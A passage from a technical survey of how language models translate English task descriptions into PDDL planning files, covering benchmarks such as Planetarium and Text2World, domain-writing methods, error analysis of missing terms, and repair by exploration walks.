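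The stricter comparison can also miss a mix-up between objects that start in interchangeable positions, because it doesn't check which real object each name refers to. Suppose blocks a and b both start on the table, the user asks for a on b, and the model writes `(on b a)`. Swapping the two names leaves the initial state unchanged and turns the wrong goal into the right one, so the comparison treats the files as equivalent. But if a is a particular red block and b a particular blue one, the robot puts the wrong block on top.

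### The dataset

Planetarium contains 145,918 English descriptions, each paired with a correct problem file. Zuo and colleagues wrote templates for 25 arrangements of objects, combined them into 73 tasks, and had a program fill in the details for problems of many sizes. The initial state and the goal can each be described explicitly or abstractly.

| Domain | Pairs | Both parts explicit | One part abstract | Both abstract | More than 40 facts | Pairs in the test set |
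|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 85,605 | 22,595 | 40,304 | 22,706 | 74,631 | 4,993 |
| Gripper | 54,141 | 13,683 | 23,031 | 17,427 | 38,167 | 4,778 |
| Floortile | 6,172 | 2,289 | 1,590 | 2,293 | 3,352 | 6,172 |

The test tasks in Blocksworld and Gripper use configurations that are not in the training set, and Floortile has no training tasks. The benchmark's Floortile is simpler than the competition version used in the LLM+P experiments. It omits the `left` and `down` predicates, which halves the number of adjacency facts, and the rule that restricts which tiles a robot can cross.

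### One average, three very different scores

For the best-known result, Zuo and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the English description and the domain file but no worked example. Of the files it produced, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. About three in four of the solvable files therefore failed the equivalence test. Abstract descriptions and large numbers of facts made the tasks harder.

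The 24.8% is an average over three domains. GPT-4o got 65.5% of the Blocksworld files right, 8.8% of the Floortile files and none of the Gripper files. A different choice of domains could have produced a very different average.

The zero in Gripper is suspicious because the domain is one of the simplest in planning. Zuo and colleagues trace a significant portion of the errors to object types. Blocksworld and Gripper both have typed and untyped versions, and the benchmark uses the untyped ones. In untyped Gripper, ordinary facts record what kind of object each one is.

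```
; without types, as in the benchmark
(:objects ball1 room1 left)
(:init (ball ball1) (room room1) (gripper left) ...)

; with types
(:objects ball1 - ball  room1 - room  left - gripper)
```

The prompt included the untyped domain file, but the models kept adding types, probably because their training data included typed versions. When Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, accuracy rose substantially, though they do not report by how much.

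### Misunderstanding or convention?

These errors matter even though a person would understand the same situation from either version, because a formalizer has to write for the domain file it is given. Deleting the types is enough to fix them in Blocksworld, but in Gripper the fix can also require adding missing facts. If the model declared ball1 as a ball in the object list but left out `(ball ball1)`, the precondition for picking it up is never true under the untyped rules.

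The published figures show that types can explain only part of the roughly 70-point gap between solvable and correct files. The complaint about types concerns only Blocksworld and Gripper. Even if types were the only error in every wrong file in those two domains, ignoring them would raise the average share of correct files to (100 + 100 + 8.8) / 3, or 69.6%. Since 94.4% of files were solvable, about 25 points of the gap must have another cause.

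Types probably contribute less than that limit allows, judging by the results after fine-tuning. Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, on the benchmark's own examples, all of which come from the two untyped domains. That should have broken the habit of adding types. The fine-tuned model scored highest in the study, but only 34.2%. Even if it failed every Floortile task, it averaged at most 51% on the two untyped domains. The training capped each example at 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have hurt the model on the longest files. A smaller Gemma model did extremely well on most tasks when its training included the same kinds of task, so the models may have learned particular arrangements more than translation in general.

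Some of the 70 points come from invented types, which a user of a standard planner would have noticed, so not all of these errors should be called silent failures. If 94.4% of all files were solvable, then at least 83% of the Gripper files were, but none were correct. General planners could not reliably solve the larger tasks quickly, so the researchers built special planners for Blocksworld and Gripper, and their software evidently accepted invented types. An ordinary planner that reads the problem file together with the domain file would normally stop at an undeclared type and report it.

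Zuo and colleagues also suggest that models do better in domains that appear often in their training data, since Blocksworld and Gripper are common introductory examples and Floortile is rarer. This is plausible, but it is based on only three domains.

### Scores of newer models

The strongest recent models make few of these mistakes. In September 2026, *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* reported results on about 60 Planetarium tasks, as part of a study of automatic repair. The figures here are for the first attempt, before repair, and are percentages of the tasks each model completed. "Same facts" means the file matches the reference fact for fact after renaming, without completing the goals.

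| Model | Equivalent, no example | Equivalent, one example | Same facts, no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3 | 40.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 73.4 |

The last column shows the effect of completing the goals. Without an example, Opus 4.7 described the right task in 58 of 60 files, but only 44 files contained the same facts as the reference. A fact-for-fact comparison would have marked 14 correct files as wrong.

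These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 24.8%. The prompt told the models to use only types that fit the domain file, and failing to do this had greatly lowered earlier models' scores. The tasks were also small. Together with similar tasks from another benchmark, they averaged 13 initial facts and 5 goal facts, while four-fifths of Planetarium's files have more than 40 facts. Still, GPT-4.1-mini scored 18.3% with the same prompt, so the tasks were not trivial.

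At least 23 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 files could be solved but described the wrong task, and type errors cannot explain any of them. After up to two rounds of correction, all 60 files obeyed the domain file, including its types. The planner solved 39 of them, but only 16 were equivalent to the reference. In Gripper, the language model that reviewed the files most often flagged facts about where the balls were, which ones the robot was carrying and which grippers were free.

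### Where the test stops

Each domain needs its own hand-written rules for completing goals, and Planetarium has them for only three domains. It has none for Depot, Logistics and Satellite, so the 2026 study had to compare those files with the reference fact for fact, and a mismatch in that comparison doesn't prove that a file is wrong. GPT-5.5 matched the reference on 65% of those tasks without a worked example and on 95% with one. The example probably taught it more about how the reference files record things than about what the descriptions meant.

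Planetarium can also reject correct files because it relies on a single reference file. Suppose a model lists the table as an object in Blocksworld and then never uses it. The plans are the same as for the reference file, but the number of objects differs, so the test rejects the model's file.

A program assembled the English descriptions from templates, which made some of them unclear. One Gripper description includes the phrase "1 balls are distributed across the same number of grippers", which a person might have to read twice. Such sentences may have caused some of the models' mistakes. But the templates also make translation easier than it would be with everyday requests, because they describe every task in the same few patterns.

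Laule and colleagues point out that Planetarium also assumes a fixed domain file. Its equivalence test depends on this assumption because it renames only objects. If one problem file contains `(on a b)` and another, written for a different domain file, contains `(above a b)`, renaming the blocks won't make them match, even if the two predicates mean the same thing. The test therefore cannot grade a model that invents its own predicates and actions.

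## Writing the rules of a domain from text

In the cases so far, an expert had written the domain file, so the language model could use the expert's predicates. A model that writes the domain file must invent the predicates itself. It must also use them consistently, because actions in PDDL affect each other only through shared facts, which one action makes true and another requires.

Suppose a model writes these two actions for a robot that can open doors:

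```
(:action open-door
  :parameters (?d)
  :precondition (closed ?d)
  :effect (and (not (closed ?d)) (opened ?d)))

(:action walk-through
  :parameters (?d)
  :precondition (door-open ?d)
  :effect (on-other-side ?d))
```

Each action makes sense on its own, and a parser accepts the file if it declares both `opened` and `door-open`. But no action makes `door-open` true, so a robot that starts at a closed door can open it but never walk through, and the planner finds no plan.

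The same mismatch can also cause a silent failure. Suppose the door starts open, which the problem file records as `(door-open door1)`, and a `close-door` action with no preconditions deletes `(opened ?d)`. The robot can close the door and still walk through it, because `door-open` remains true. A wrong rule like this affects every task in the domain, rather than just one as a wrong fact in a problem file would.

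### One action at a time

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, tried to keep actions consistent by giving the model a growing list of predicates. They start from a robot with a fixed set of skills, each with a short description in English. GPT-4 then writes the domain file in six steps:

1. The prompt describes the robot, its surroundings and one skill. It also includes example actions from Blocksworld, the permitted object types and the list of predicates so far, which starts empty.
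2. GPT-4 writes the parameters, preconditions and effects of the action, and defines any new predicates in English.
3. The new predicates go on the list, and GPT-4 moves on to the next skill.
4. After the last skill, GPT-4 writes every action again, this time with the full list in the prompt from the start.
5. A validator checks the file, and GPT-4 corrects the syntax errors it reports.
6. GPT-4 translates the actions into English. A person reads them and replies with corrections, also in English, and GPT-4 changes the PDDL to match.

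For example, when GPT-4 came to the skill of switching on a small appliance, the list already contained `robot-at`, for the robot's position, and `object-in-on`, for an object's location. GPT-4 added `appliance-on`.

The second pass is needed because an early action may depend on a predicate that only a later action introduces. For example, when GPT-4 writes the action for taking something out of a piece of furniture, it may omit the condition that the furniture must be open. It can add that condition on the second pass, once it has created the predicate for the action of opening furniture.

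The messages in step 5 are short and specific. In one example, the error was that the second argument of `object-on` should be a piece of furniture or an appliance, but the action had supplied a household object. GPT-4 found the faulty line and replaced it.

### What the corrections cost

Guan and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023 on three domains, one for a household robot with one arm and two from planning competitions. Graduate students who knew PDDL checked the files by hand and counted the corrections needed. A literal is a predicate, or its negation, in a precondition or effect.

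| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | Errors by GPT-4 | Errors by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | at least 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | at least 94 |
| Total | 41 | 433 | 59 | at least 350 |

Only 3 of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors. The other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. In the action for picking up an object from a piece of furniture, GPT-4 did not account for something being stacked on top of the object, although the list already contained predicates about stacking. In the action for mashing food in a blender, it both deleted and added the fact that the food was in its container. PDDL applies additions after deletions, so the food would have stayed in the container.

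Correcting the 56 factual errors took 59 messages. A typical message told GPT-4 that an item can no longer be picked up after being mashed. One message had to repeat an earlier correction, and two dealt with new errors GPT-4 had introduced. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to correct the same errors in GPT-4's files, it could not fix them all and sometimes added new ones.

The researchers then tried the corrected files on 48 tasks. They supplied the initial states, and GPT-4 translated the goals. Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the Household tasks and all of the Logistics tasks, and the only failures came from badly translated goals. Without the planner, GPT-4 succeeded on 15% of the Household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks. These results show the value of a correct domain file, but not how well GPT-4's uncorrected files would have worked.

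GPT-4 made about 2.4 errors per action in Household and 0.3 in the other two domains, Logistics and Tyreworld. The gap may be partly due to Household's stricter physical rules, and partly to GPT-4 having memorized the Logistics and Tyreworld files, which had been public for years. *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorization by giving GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of a domain file and measuring how much of the rest it reproduced. The average rate was 0.47 for domains from earlier studies, including this one, and 0.04 for the domains in the paper's own benchmark.

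### From a few sentences to a plan

The user of Guan and colleagues' method still has to list the skills and the object types. Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), in *NL2Plan*, wanted a system that needs only a short description of the task. Their system has six steps, shown here with a delivery task:

1. **Type extraction.** The model lists the kinds of object involved, such as trucks, planes and packages.
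2. **Hierarchy construction.** It arranges them in a tree, for example with trucks and planes under vehicles.
3. **Action extraction.** It describes the necessary actions in English, such as loading a package or flying a plane.
4. **Action construction.** It writes each action in PDDL, using Guan and colleagues' growing list and second pass.
5. **Task extraction.** It writes the objects, initial state and goal.
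6. **Planning.** A planner searches for a plan, and the system reports "No plan found" if the search fails.

In each of the first five steps, a person or a second copy of the model can suggest changes once. A validator also checks the PDDL from steps 4 and 5. If errors remain after eight rounds, the system uses the file anyway.

The first version, from May 2024, used GPT-4 and solved 10 of 15 tasks. GPT-4 alone, prompted to think step by step, solved 2. One test domain is a graph puzzle in which the player starts with a set of nodes and swaps them one at a time to reach another set, without ever holding two linked nodes.

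| Domain | Solved, out of 3 | What went wrong in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 | – |
| Tyreworld | 2 | the problem file had the car's boot already open |
| Household | 1 | two faulty problem files; the system reported no plan |
| Graph puzzle | 1 | links between nodes ran in one direction only |
| Graph puzzle, with modelling advice | 3 | – |

The system recognised 2 of its 5 failures, both in Household. In the other 3, it returned an invalid plan.

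All three of those tasks had errors in both files. In Tyreworld, the action for lowering a car required the robot to have the jack, when it should have given the jack back. In the graph puzzle, the rules never allowed a player to replace a node with one of its neighbours. Gestrin and colleagues note that with correct problem files, the planner would have found no plan for any of these tasks. That failure would have been visible, but the errors in the problem files hid it by opening up other routes to the goal. For instance, if a link is missing in one direction, the planner can treat two linked nodes as unlinked and hold both.

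The 15 tasks tested the writing of only five domain files, because the system wrote one for the easiest task in each row of the table and reused it for the other two. In Tyreworld and Household, the harder tasks needed more types, predicates and actions, which the researchers added by hand.

The second copy of the model had mixed results as a reviewer. In step 1, GPT-4 had listed some actions and predicates as types, and the reviews led it to remove 88% of the invalid types. In step 4, the reviewer suggested changes to 53% of the actions, but 21% of its advice would have made them worse. The whole process used about 102,000 tokens on average, mostly to write the actions, compared with 630 when GPT-4 planned directly. Reusing a domain file cuts the tokens needed for a new task to about 14% of the full amount.

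Gestrin and colleagues' October 2025 revision of the study covers seven domains, five of them new and so absent from the model's training data. NL2Plan did better on these domains than a language model that wrote both files directly and corrected them with a validator.

### Grading rules when the names can differ

Two good files for the same domain may share no predicates, so one way to grade a model's file is to give the model the predicates and compare only what it writes in the actions. Hu and colleagues do this in Text2World, a benchmark of 103 domains chosen from 1,801 public PDDL files. The model also gets each action's name, parameters and a brief description, and has to work out the preconditions and effects.

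The table shows results for four models after up to three rounds of syntax correction, except in the first column. The scores for preconditions and effects are F1 scores, which reach 100 only if the model writes every term in the reference and no others. A file that does not parse scores 0.

| Model | Parseable at first (%) | Parseable after correction (%) | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
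| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 89.1 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| o3-mini | 54.5 | 84.2 | 50.4 | 53.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 45.0 |

Syntax errors account for part of these low scores. Two worked examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for preconditions from 44 to 71, largely because more of its files parsed. But DeepSeek-R1 averaged only about 73 even on the files that parsed. The researchers examined Claude's errors by hand and found that most came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects.

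All the models did better when the descriptions spelled out the preconditions and effects, though even these descriptions can be incomplete. In a domain where a robot moves on a grid with locked doors, the detailed description of `unlock` says that the lock is no longer locked afterwards. The reference action deletes `locked` and adds `open`, which `move` requires. A model that followed the description exactly would leave out `open`, so the robot could unlock a door but not go through it.

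Comparing terms also penalises harmless differences, such as a redundant precondition. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares sets of plans instead. A plan contains only the names of actions and objects, so it can run in two domains with different predicates if the actions have the same names and parameters. If plans from each domain work in the other, the rules are probably equivalent, at least for the problems tested.

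In *ALPSBench* (2026), Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues applied this test to 24 domains they wrote themselves, so that no model could have memorised them. They plan to keep the reference files private and let researchers submit answers for grading. They tested nine models released between 2023 and 2025, again supplying the predicates.

After syntax correction, the strongest models' files nearly always parsed, but few were equivalent to the reference. The researchers used a strict test of equivalence. They generated up to 100 plans for each of two problems per domain, and a domain failed if any plan did not work in both files. GPT-5-mini did best, producing equivalent files for 5 of the 16 easy and medium domains.

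GPT-5-mini got that result with only the names and parameters of the actions, and adding a one-line description of each action generally didn't help. The models seem to rely on what an action called `light-fire` or `pick-up-package` usually does. Relying on names won't work for unusual rules. In the benchmark's firefighting domain, for example, a firefighter who picks up debris has to put it down before moving, and a model can learn this only from the description of the domain.

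For the eight hard domains, the researchers checked one reference plan against the model's rules and one of the model's plans against the reference rules. With the best model, both plans worked for 34% of the problems. The most common fault was that the model's rules were too permissive, so the reference plan worked but the model's plan did not.

*SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 30 drone domains, covering tasks such as deliveries, inspections and watering plants. The model isn't given the predicates. It writes one action at a time and keeps a running list of the predicates it has used, as in Guan and colleagues' method, and the prompt includes a similar action from another domain as an example. For each object, the model also has to state what must be true before the action and what changes afterwards. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the domains, a planner solved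 95% of the 270 test problems.

Huang and colleagues then tested the reference plans in the generated domains and the generated plans in the reference domains. The reference plans worked more often. Missing preconditions would produce this result, because an action with too few preconditions can be used in every state where the correct action can, and in other states too.

They also found that solving more problems doesn't necessarily mean the rules are better. When they added step-by-step reasoning to the prompt without the similar example, more problems were solved with GPT-4.1-mini's domains, but the plans did slightly worse in both directions. Similar examples improved the results in both directions, but they may have made the test easier because the collection includes several closely related domains, such as `Delivery`, `DeliveryCapacity` and `DeliveryPriority`, even though the system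 never retrieved examples from the domain it was writing.

Laule and colleagues also let the model choose the predicates. Their benchmark, NL-pddlgym, has 23 domain descriptions that don't mention predicates. They grade a plan by running it in a simulated environment, so any choice of predicates is acceptable if the plan works. However, a working plan tests only the rules it uses, and they do not claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals.

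### Reviewing the rules

Supporters of these methods can reply that a domain file doesn't need to be perfect at first, because a person can review it. Guan and colleagues point out that this person corrects each rule once, whereas someone who checks a language model's plans may have to correct the same mistake many times. They also argue that reviewing rules is no harder than reviewing plans, since a person must keep the rules in mind to judge a plan. Writing 59 short messages is little work for 41 actions that a robot can use indefinitely.

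But experts had already found the errors that those 59 messages corrected. Guan and colleagues didn't test whether someone who doesn't know PDDL could find the errors from the English version, and finding them is probably harder than correcting them.

Language models have also had trouble finding semantic errors in domain files. Hu and colleagues asked a model to judge whether files written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained such errors, and compared its answers with human annotators' labels. The model was right 55% of the time and caught 45% of the faulty files. The reported rates imply that about half the files were faulty, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

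Tantakoun and colleagues got better results in 2026 with an easier test. They took single actions, planted an error in some, and in most questions told the model what kind of error to look for. On yes-or-no questions, the nine models caught 88% of the errors but also flagged 29% of the correct actions. Missing terms were harder to spot than added ones. Without worked examples, the models correctly answered 83% of the yes-or-no questions about added terms and 71% of those about missing terms. When not told what kind of error to look for, the best model, o4-mini, gave a fully correct diagnosis 75% of the time.

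People are also likely to find missing terms hard to spot, because nothing on the page marks the omission. "The robot can pick up an object if it is next to it and its hand is empty" sounds complete, even though it doesn't require that the object have nothing on top of it. To notice this, a reviewer has to remember that another action lets the robot stack things, and know that this robot can't lift an object from under another. The reviewer also has to know that PDDL leaves a fact unchanged unless an action's effects mention it. A person would assume that the robot can't pick up a whole potato after mashing it, but the planner will still allow this unless the mashing action explicitly rules it out.

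An English translation can even hide an error. In the door example, both `(opened ?d)` and `(door-open ?d)` would become "the door is open", so someone who reads only the English has no reason to suspect that the actions use different predicates. A program can find this error by listing which actions add, delete and require each predicate. The list would show that `walk-through` requires `door-open` but no action adds it. However, this check can't find a precondition that nobody wrote.

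Knowing how to model a domain also helps. In Gestrin and colleagues' graph puzzle, the system solved all three tasks instead of one when the description asked it to split each swap into two actions, one to remove a node and one to add a node. The researchers took this idea from an existing expert model, and a user who understood the puzzle but not PDDL might never have thought of it.

A reviewer who knows the domain but not the notation can test the rules by giving the planner tasks that should be impossible. If the robot has no way to move a cup that is standing on a plate, the planner should find no plan for picking up the plate. If it finds one, a precondition is probably missing. Some researchers have automated part of this work by letting the system try actions in the environment and correct its rules when the results differ from its predictions.

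## How much damage one missing term does

A system that corrects its own domain file first needs a sign that the file is wrong. The most obvious sign is that the planner finds no plan. Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, measured how often this happens when a domain file is damaged. They then built a system that finds errors by trying out actions, whereas Guan and colleagues had relied on a person to find them.

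Researchers took correct domain files from 15 planning environments and deleted up to ten random terms from the actions. A term is a single precondition or effect, such as `(clear ?x)` or `(not (arm-empty))`. They kept the correct problem files, ran a planner and counted how often it found no plan. On average, the planner found no plan 14% of the time after one deletion and about 30% of the time after three. If deletions acted independently, the figure for three would be about 36%. The measured figure may be lower because one deletion can undo the damage from another. For example, if `pick-up` no longer makes `(holding ?x)` true, the arm can't stack the block unless `stack` has also lost its precondition `(holding ?x)`.

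Mahdavi and colleagues present these figures as evidence of brittleness. They expect real translations to fail more often, because a language model also adds wrong terms and makes mistakes in the problem file. But the planner still found a plan after 86% of the single deletions, and the experiment didn't check whether those plans would work under the original rules.

### Which errors stop the planner

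For tasks whose preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, the transition rule for PDDL actions shows which deletions can leave no plan. This argument is derived from the rule and is not a finding of the paper.

Take a plan that works under the correct rules, then delete one precondition or one "becomes false" effect and run the same plan again. Each action adds the same facts as before and removes the same facts or fewer. So if the old state s is contained in the new state t, the next old state is contained in the next new one:

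(s − del) ∪ add ⊆ (t − del′) ∪ add, whenever s ⊆ t and del′ ⊆ del

All the old plans still work, and new ones may appear, as with extra facts in the initial state. Deleting a "becomes true" effect can break old plans and creates no new ones, because later actions have fewer facts to use. Adding a wrong term reverses each result.

| Kind of term | Missing from the action | Wrongly added to the action |
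|---|---|---|
| Precondition | can only admit plans | can only rule out plans |
| "Becomes true" effect | can only rule out plans | can only admit plans |
| "Becomes false" effect | can only admit plans | can only rule out plans |

Planner designers use the same property deliberately. To estimate how far a state is from the goal, a planner can ignore all "becomes false" effects and solve the resulting easier task. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) extends this technique to numbers. One of its conditions for such a simplification is that any real plan must also work in the simplified task.

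The four Blocksworld actions contain 27 terms, nine of each kind. Suppose `stack` loses the precondition `(holding ?x)`. The task of reversing the tower with C on B on A, which normally takes six steps, now takes two:

```
(stack B C)
(stack A B)
```

C is clear at the start, so the planner can "stack" B on it without lifting anything. That makes B clear, and the planner can then stack A on B in the same way. VAL accepts the plan if it checks the plan against the same faulty domain file.

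A missing "becomes false" effect can be just as harmful. Suppose `put-down` no longer deletes `(holding ?x)`, and the goal is `(on C A)`, starting from the same tower. The correct rules require six steps, because the arm has to set C and then B on the table before it picks C up again. Under the faulty rules, four are enough:

```
(unstack C B)
(put-down C)
(unstack B A)
(stack C A)
```

At the last step, C is on the table and the arm is holding B, but C still counts as held. Neither of these errors produces a warning, though a real robot would fail at that step.

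If `put-down` instead loses the "becomes true" effect `(arm-empty)`, the arm can set C on the table but never lift anything again, and the planner finds no way to reverse the tower. A precondition that can never be true can have the same result. If `pick-up` requires `(on ?x ?x)`, no block qualifies, since a block can't be on itself. In *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), algorithms that searched for ways to make tasks unsolvable produced this kind of change. They also made an action require a fact that only that action could make true.

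For the reversal task, deleting any one of the nine "becomes true" effects except `(on-table ?x)` in `put-down` leaves no plan. The plan never needs that effect because C stays where the arm puts it. So 8 of the 27 possible deletions, or 30%, stop the planner on this task. The other 19 keep the original six-step plan available, but some, like the missing `(holding ?x)`, also allow a shorter plan that can't work.

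A low rate of failed searches is therefore weak evidence that a domain can tolerate errors. In tasks of this kind, the rate of failed searches after single deletions can't exceed the share of terms that are "becomes true" effects, however much harm the other deletions do.

The rule is less clear-cut when an action can require a fact to be false, because one missing term can then allow some plans and rule out others. In the tower-building domain Termes, if placing a block does not make `(has-block)` false, the robot can place the same block over and over. But it can't pick up a block from the structure, because `remove-block` requires `(has-block)` to be false.

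### What a failed search leaves out

When a search fails, the planner may have tried thousands of paths, but it has no plan to return. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a language model then has no information about which part of the domain or problem file to change. In the reversal task, all eight harmful deletions give the same result, "no plan".

A plan known to work is much more informative. If someone runs the correct six-step plan on the domain file in which `put-down` lacks `(arm-empty)`, the first two steps succeed and the third fails because the arm doesn't count as empty. Some earlier action should have made that fact true, and `put-down` is the obvious candidate. In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023) gave a repair program one valid plan for each flawed domain. The program found the smallest repair within a second for every domain in their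 benchmark except one. In *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot also repair domains that reject a valid plan. They remove a condition or an effect, or add an effect, because these changes can make the domain accept the plan.

Revealing a missing precondition takes a plan known to fail, because a valid plan runs with or without that precondition. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) extended the repair program to accept plans that the flawed domain allows but that fail in reality, each marked with the action that fails. It also proved that finding the smallest repair is NP-complete, even when there are only failing plans and the actions are already instantiated, so no known method is fast in every case.

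The smallest repair is also often wrong. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) compared the program's repairs with those of language models on 12 competition domains with randomly added or removed terms. Measured against the changes that were actually needed, the program's repairs had an F1 score of 0.49 out of 1, and those of the best model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87. The model saw only the damaged domain file, but that file includes the names of actions and predicates, which suggest what each action should do and which the program ignores.

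However, the program's repairs satisfy all the test plans by design, while GLM 5.2's satisfied 82% on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the test plans in its prompt, had the highest average of any model, 92%, but it passed only 6% of the tests in one domain, Thoughtful. The domains are public, so the models may also have remembered some of the correct files.

### Exploration walks

Most users have no collection of test plans for a new domain. Mahdavi and colleagues generate them by random exploration. An exploration walk starts in the initial state and picks one of the legal actions at random at each step, for up to ten steps in the reported scores. The system takes walks in both directions:

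- It takes walks that work in the real environment and tries them under the generated domain file. They fail if the file is too strict.
- It takes walks that work under the generated file and tries them in the environment. They fail if the file is too permissive.

If a and b are the two success rates, averaged over walks of each length, the walk score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

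An ordinary average of a and b would give useless files too high a score. Suppose a Blocksworld file has no preconditions. Every walk that is possible in the world is also possible under the file, so a = 1. With three blocks there are 24 concrete actions, but only one of them is possible when the blocks stand in a tower. Starting from the tower, a random one-step walk generated from the file therefore works in the world with probability 1/24, and a two-step walk with probability 1/288. Averaged over lengths one to ten, b is about 0.005. The ordinary average of a and b would be about 0.50, while the harmonic mean is about 0.01.

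The score also gives partial credit where the planner gives none, as with the file in which `put-down` lacks `(arm-empty)`. A real walk from the tower must lift C, then return it to B or set it on the table with equal probability. Under the faulty file, no action can follow a `put-down`, so real walks of one or two steps always work, those of three or four steps work half the time, those of five or six a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of 39%. Every walk from the faulty file works in the world. The score is about 0.56, and each failed walk ends at an action that requires an empty arm, which is a useful clue.

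Mahdavi and colleagues tested the score by deleting random terms again and comparing pairs of damaged files. On average, the score was lower when the two files differed by more terms.

### From a failed walk to a revised file

The system starts with English descriptions of the domain and of one task, a list of objects, and the name and parameters of each action. It then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes five versions of the problem file for the task.
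2. For each version, GPT-4 writes ten candidate domain files, filling in the predicates, preconditions and effects.
3. The system calculates each candidate's walk score and keeps the best one.
4. It shows GPT-4 a walk up to the first action that failed, with a description of the state at that point.
5. GPT-4 writes ten revised candidates, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to four rounds in total.
6. The system keeps the highest-scoring pair of files. GPT-4 then translates the remaining tasks, using the finished problem file as its example.

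GPT-4 makes its changes by calling two functions, one that adds or updates predicates and one that replaces an action's preconditions and effects. In early trials, it rewrote the entire file and sometimes changed correct parts, including the actions' parameters.

In Termes, the robot can climb onto a neighbouring block. A 16-step real walk ended with the robot moving up one level, but the generated file did not allow that step. GPT-4 concluded that it had compared the two heights the wrong way round, and corrected both `move-up` and `move-down`. Its explanation contradicted itself about which height should be greater, but the revised file was correct. The original mistake may have come from the English description of Termes in the paper's appendix, which wrongly puts the destination of `move-up` one level lower than the start. Rereading that description would not have revealed the error that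 the walk exposed.

### Results on ten domains

The researchers tested the system with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on ten domains with ten tasks each. They ran each plan in the true environment, so a plan from a permissive file counted only if it worked there. The table gives the best of four runs. "One chain" uses one problem file and one domain candidate per round. The paper's introduction describes it as a single attempt without refinement, but in the description of the experiment it has up to four rounds. "Full search" uses the five problem files and ten candidates described above.

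| Domain | GPT-4 plans directly: solved (%) | One chain: solved (%) | One chain: walk score | Full search: solved (%) | Full search: walk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Childsnack | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Driverlog | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 90 | 0.94 |
| Grippers | 60 | 10 | 0.39 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Grippers, modified | 30 | 30 | 0.35 | 70 | 0.72 |
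| Hiking | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Miconic | 100 | 100 | 0.84 | 100 | 0.85 |
| Movie | 100 | 100 | 0.07 | 100 | 0.85 |
| Termes | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Average | 29 | 34 | 0.53 | 66 | 0.84 |

The full search solved about twice as many tasks as one chain, but taking the best of four runs overstates how well it works. Only 17 of the 40 runs produced a correct domain file. One run in four succeeded for Floortile, and the same was true for the modified Grippers, so a single run would probably have produced nothing usable for either.

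In Grippers, a wrong domain file was worse than none. GPT-4 solved 60% of the tasks by planning directly, but only 10% when one chain wrote the files. Mahdavi and colleagues trace the failure to a single predicate. Each robot has its own two grippers, so the correct file records a free gripper as `(free ?r ?g)`, but GPT-4 wrote `(free ?g)`, which leaves out the robot. Because nothing connects a gripper to its robot, one robot can pick up a ball with the gripper of another robot in a different room. The planner finds such plans, but the environment rejects them.

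### Perfect scores and no solved tasks

In Barman and Childsnack, the full search reached a walk score of 1.00 but solved nothing. A wrong file can get a perfect score for at least two reasons.

Walks test whether actions are possible, but not whether they achieve the goal. In Childsnack, the goal is that every child is `served`. The two serving actions make this fact true, and no action requires it. If GPT-4 left `served` out of their effects, every walk would still run and the score would stay at 1.00, but the planner would never find a plan. The same is true of a wrong goal in the problem file.

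Short random walks also spend most of their time on whichever kind of action has the most legal variants. The appendix includes a Childsnack task with six children, eight possible sandwiches and six portions each of bread and filling. At the start, about 98% of the legal actions make a sandwich, because each combination of ingredients counts as a separate action. A ten-step walk uses up most of the bread and seldom reaches a serving action, so an error in the serving actions could easily go unnoticed. Mahdavi and colleagues don't explain the Childsnack result, so both explanations are only possibilities, but they do name insufficient exploration as a limitation of random walks.

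The appendix describes a more likely cause for Barman. The correct file uses `(used ?c ?b)` to record that container c has held beverage b. The barman may refill a container with the same drink, but has to clean it before pouring a different one. GPT-4 sometimes wrote `(used ?c)`, which records that the container has been used but not which drink it held. The planner can then have the barman pour a different drink without cleaning the container first. Mahdavi and colleagues do not link this error to the runs with perfect scores, but it would be consistent with them, because a random walk has to prepare and pour a drink before the two versions behave differently.

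A chain can also succeed with a low score. One solved every Movie task with a score of 0.07, presumably because its errors affected actions or orders of actions that the tasks didn't need.

### Refining a domain without an environment

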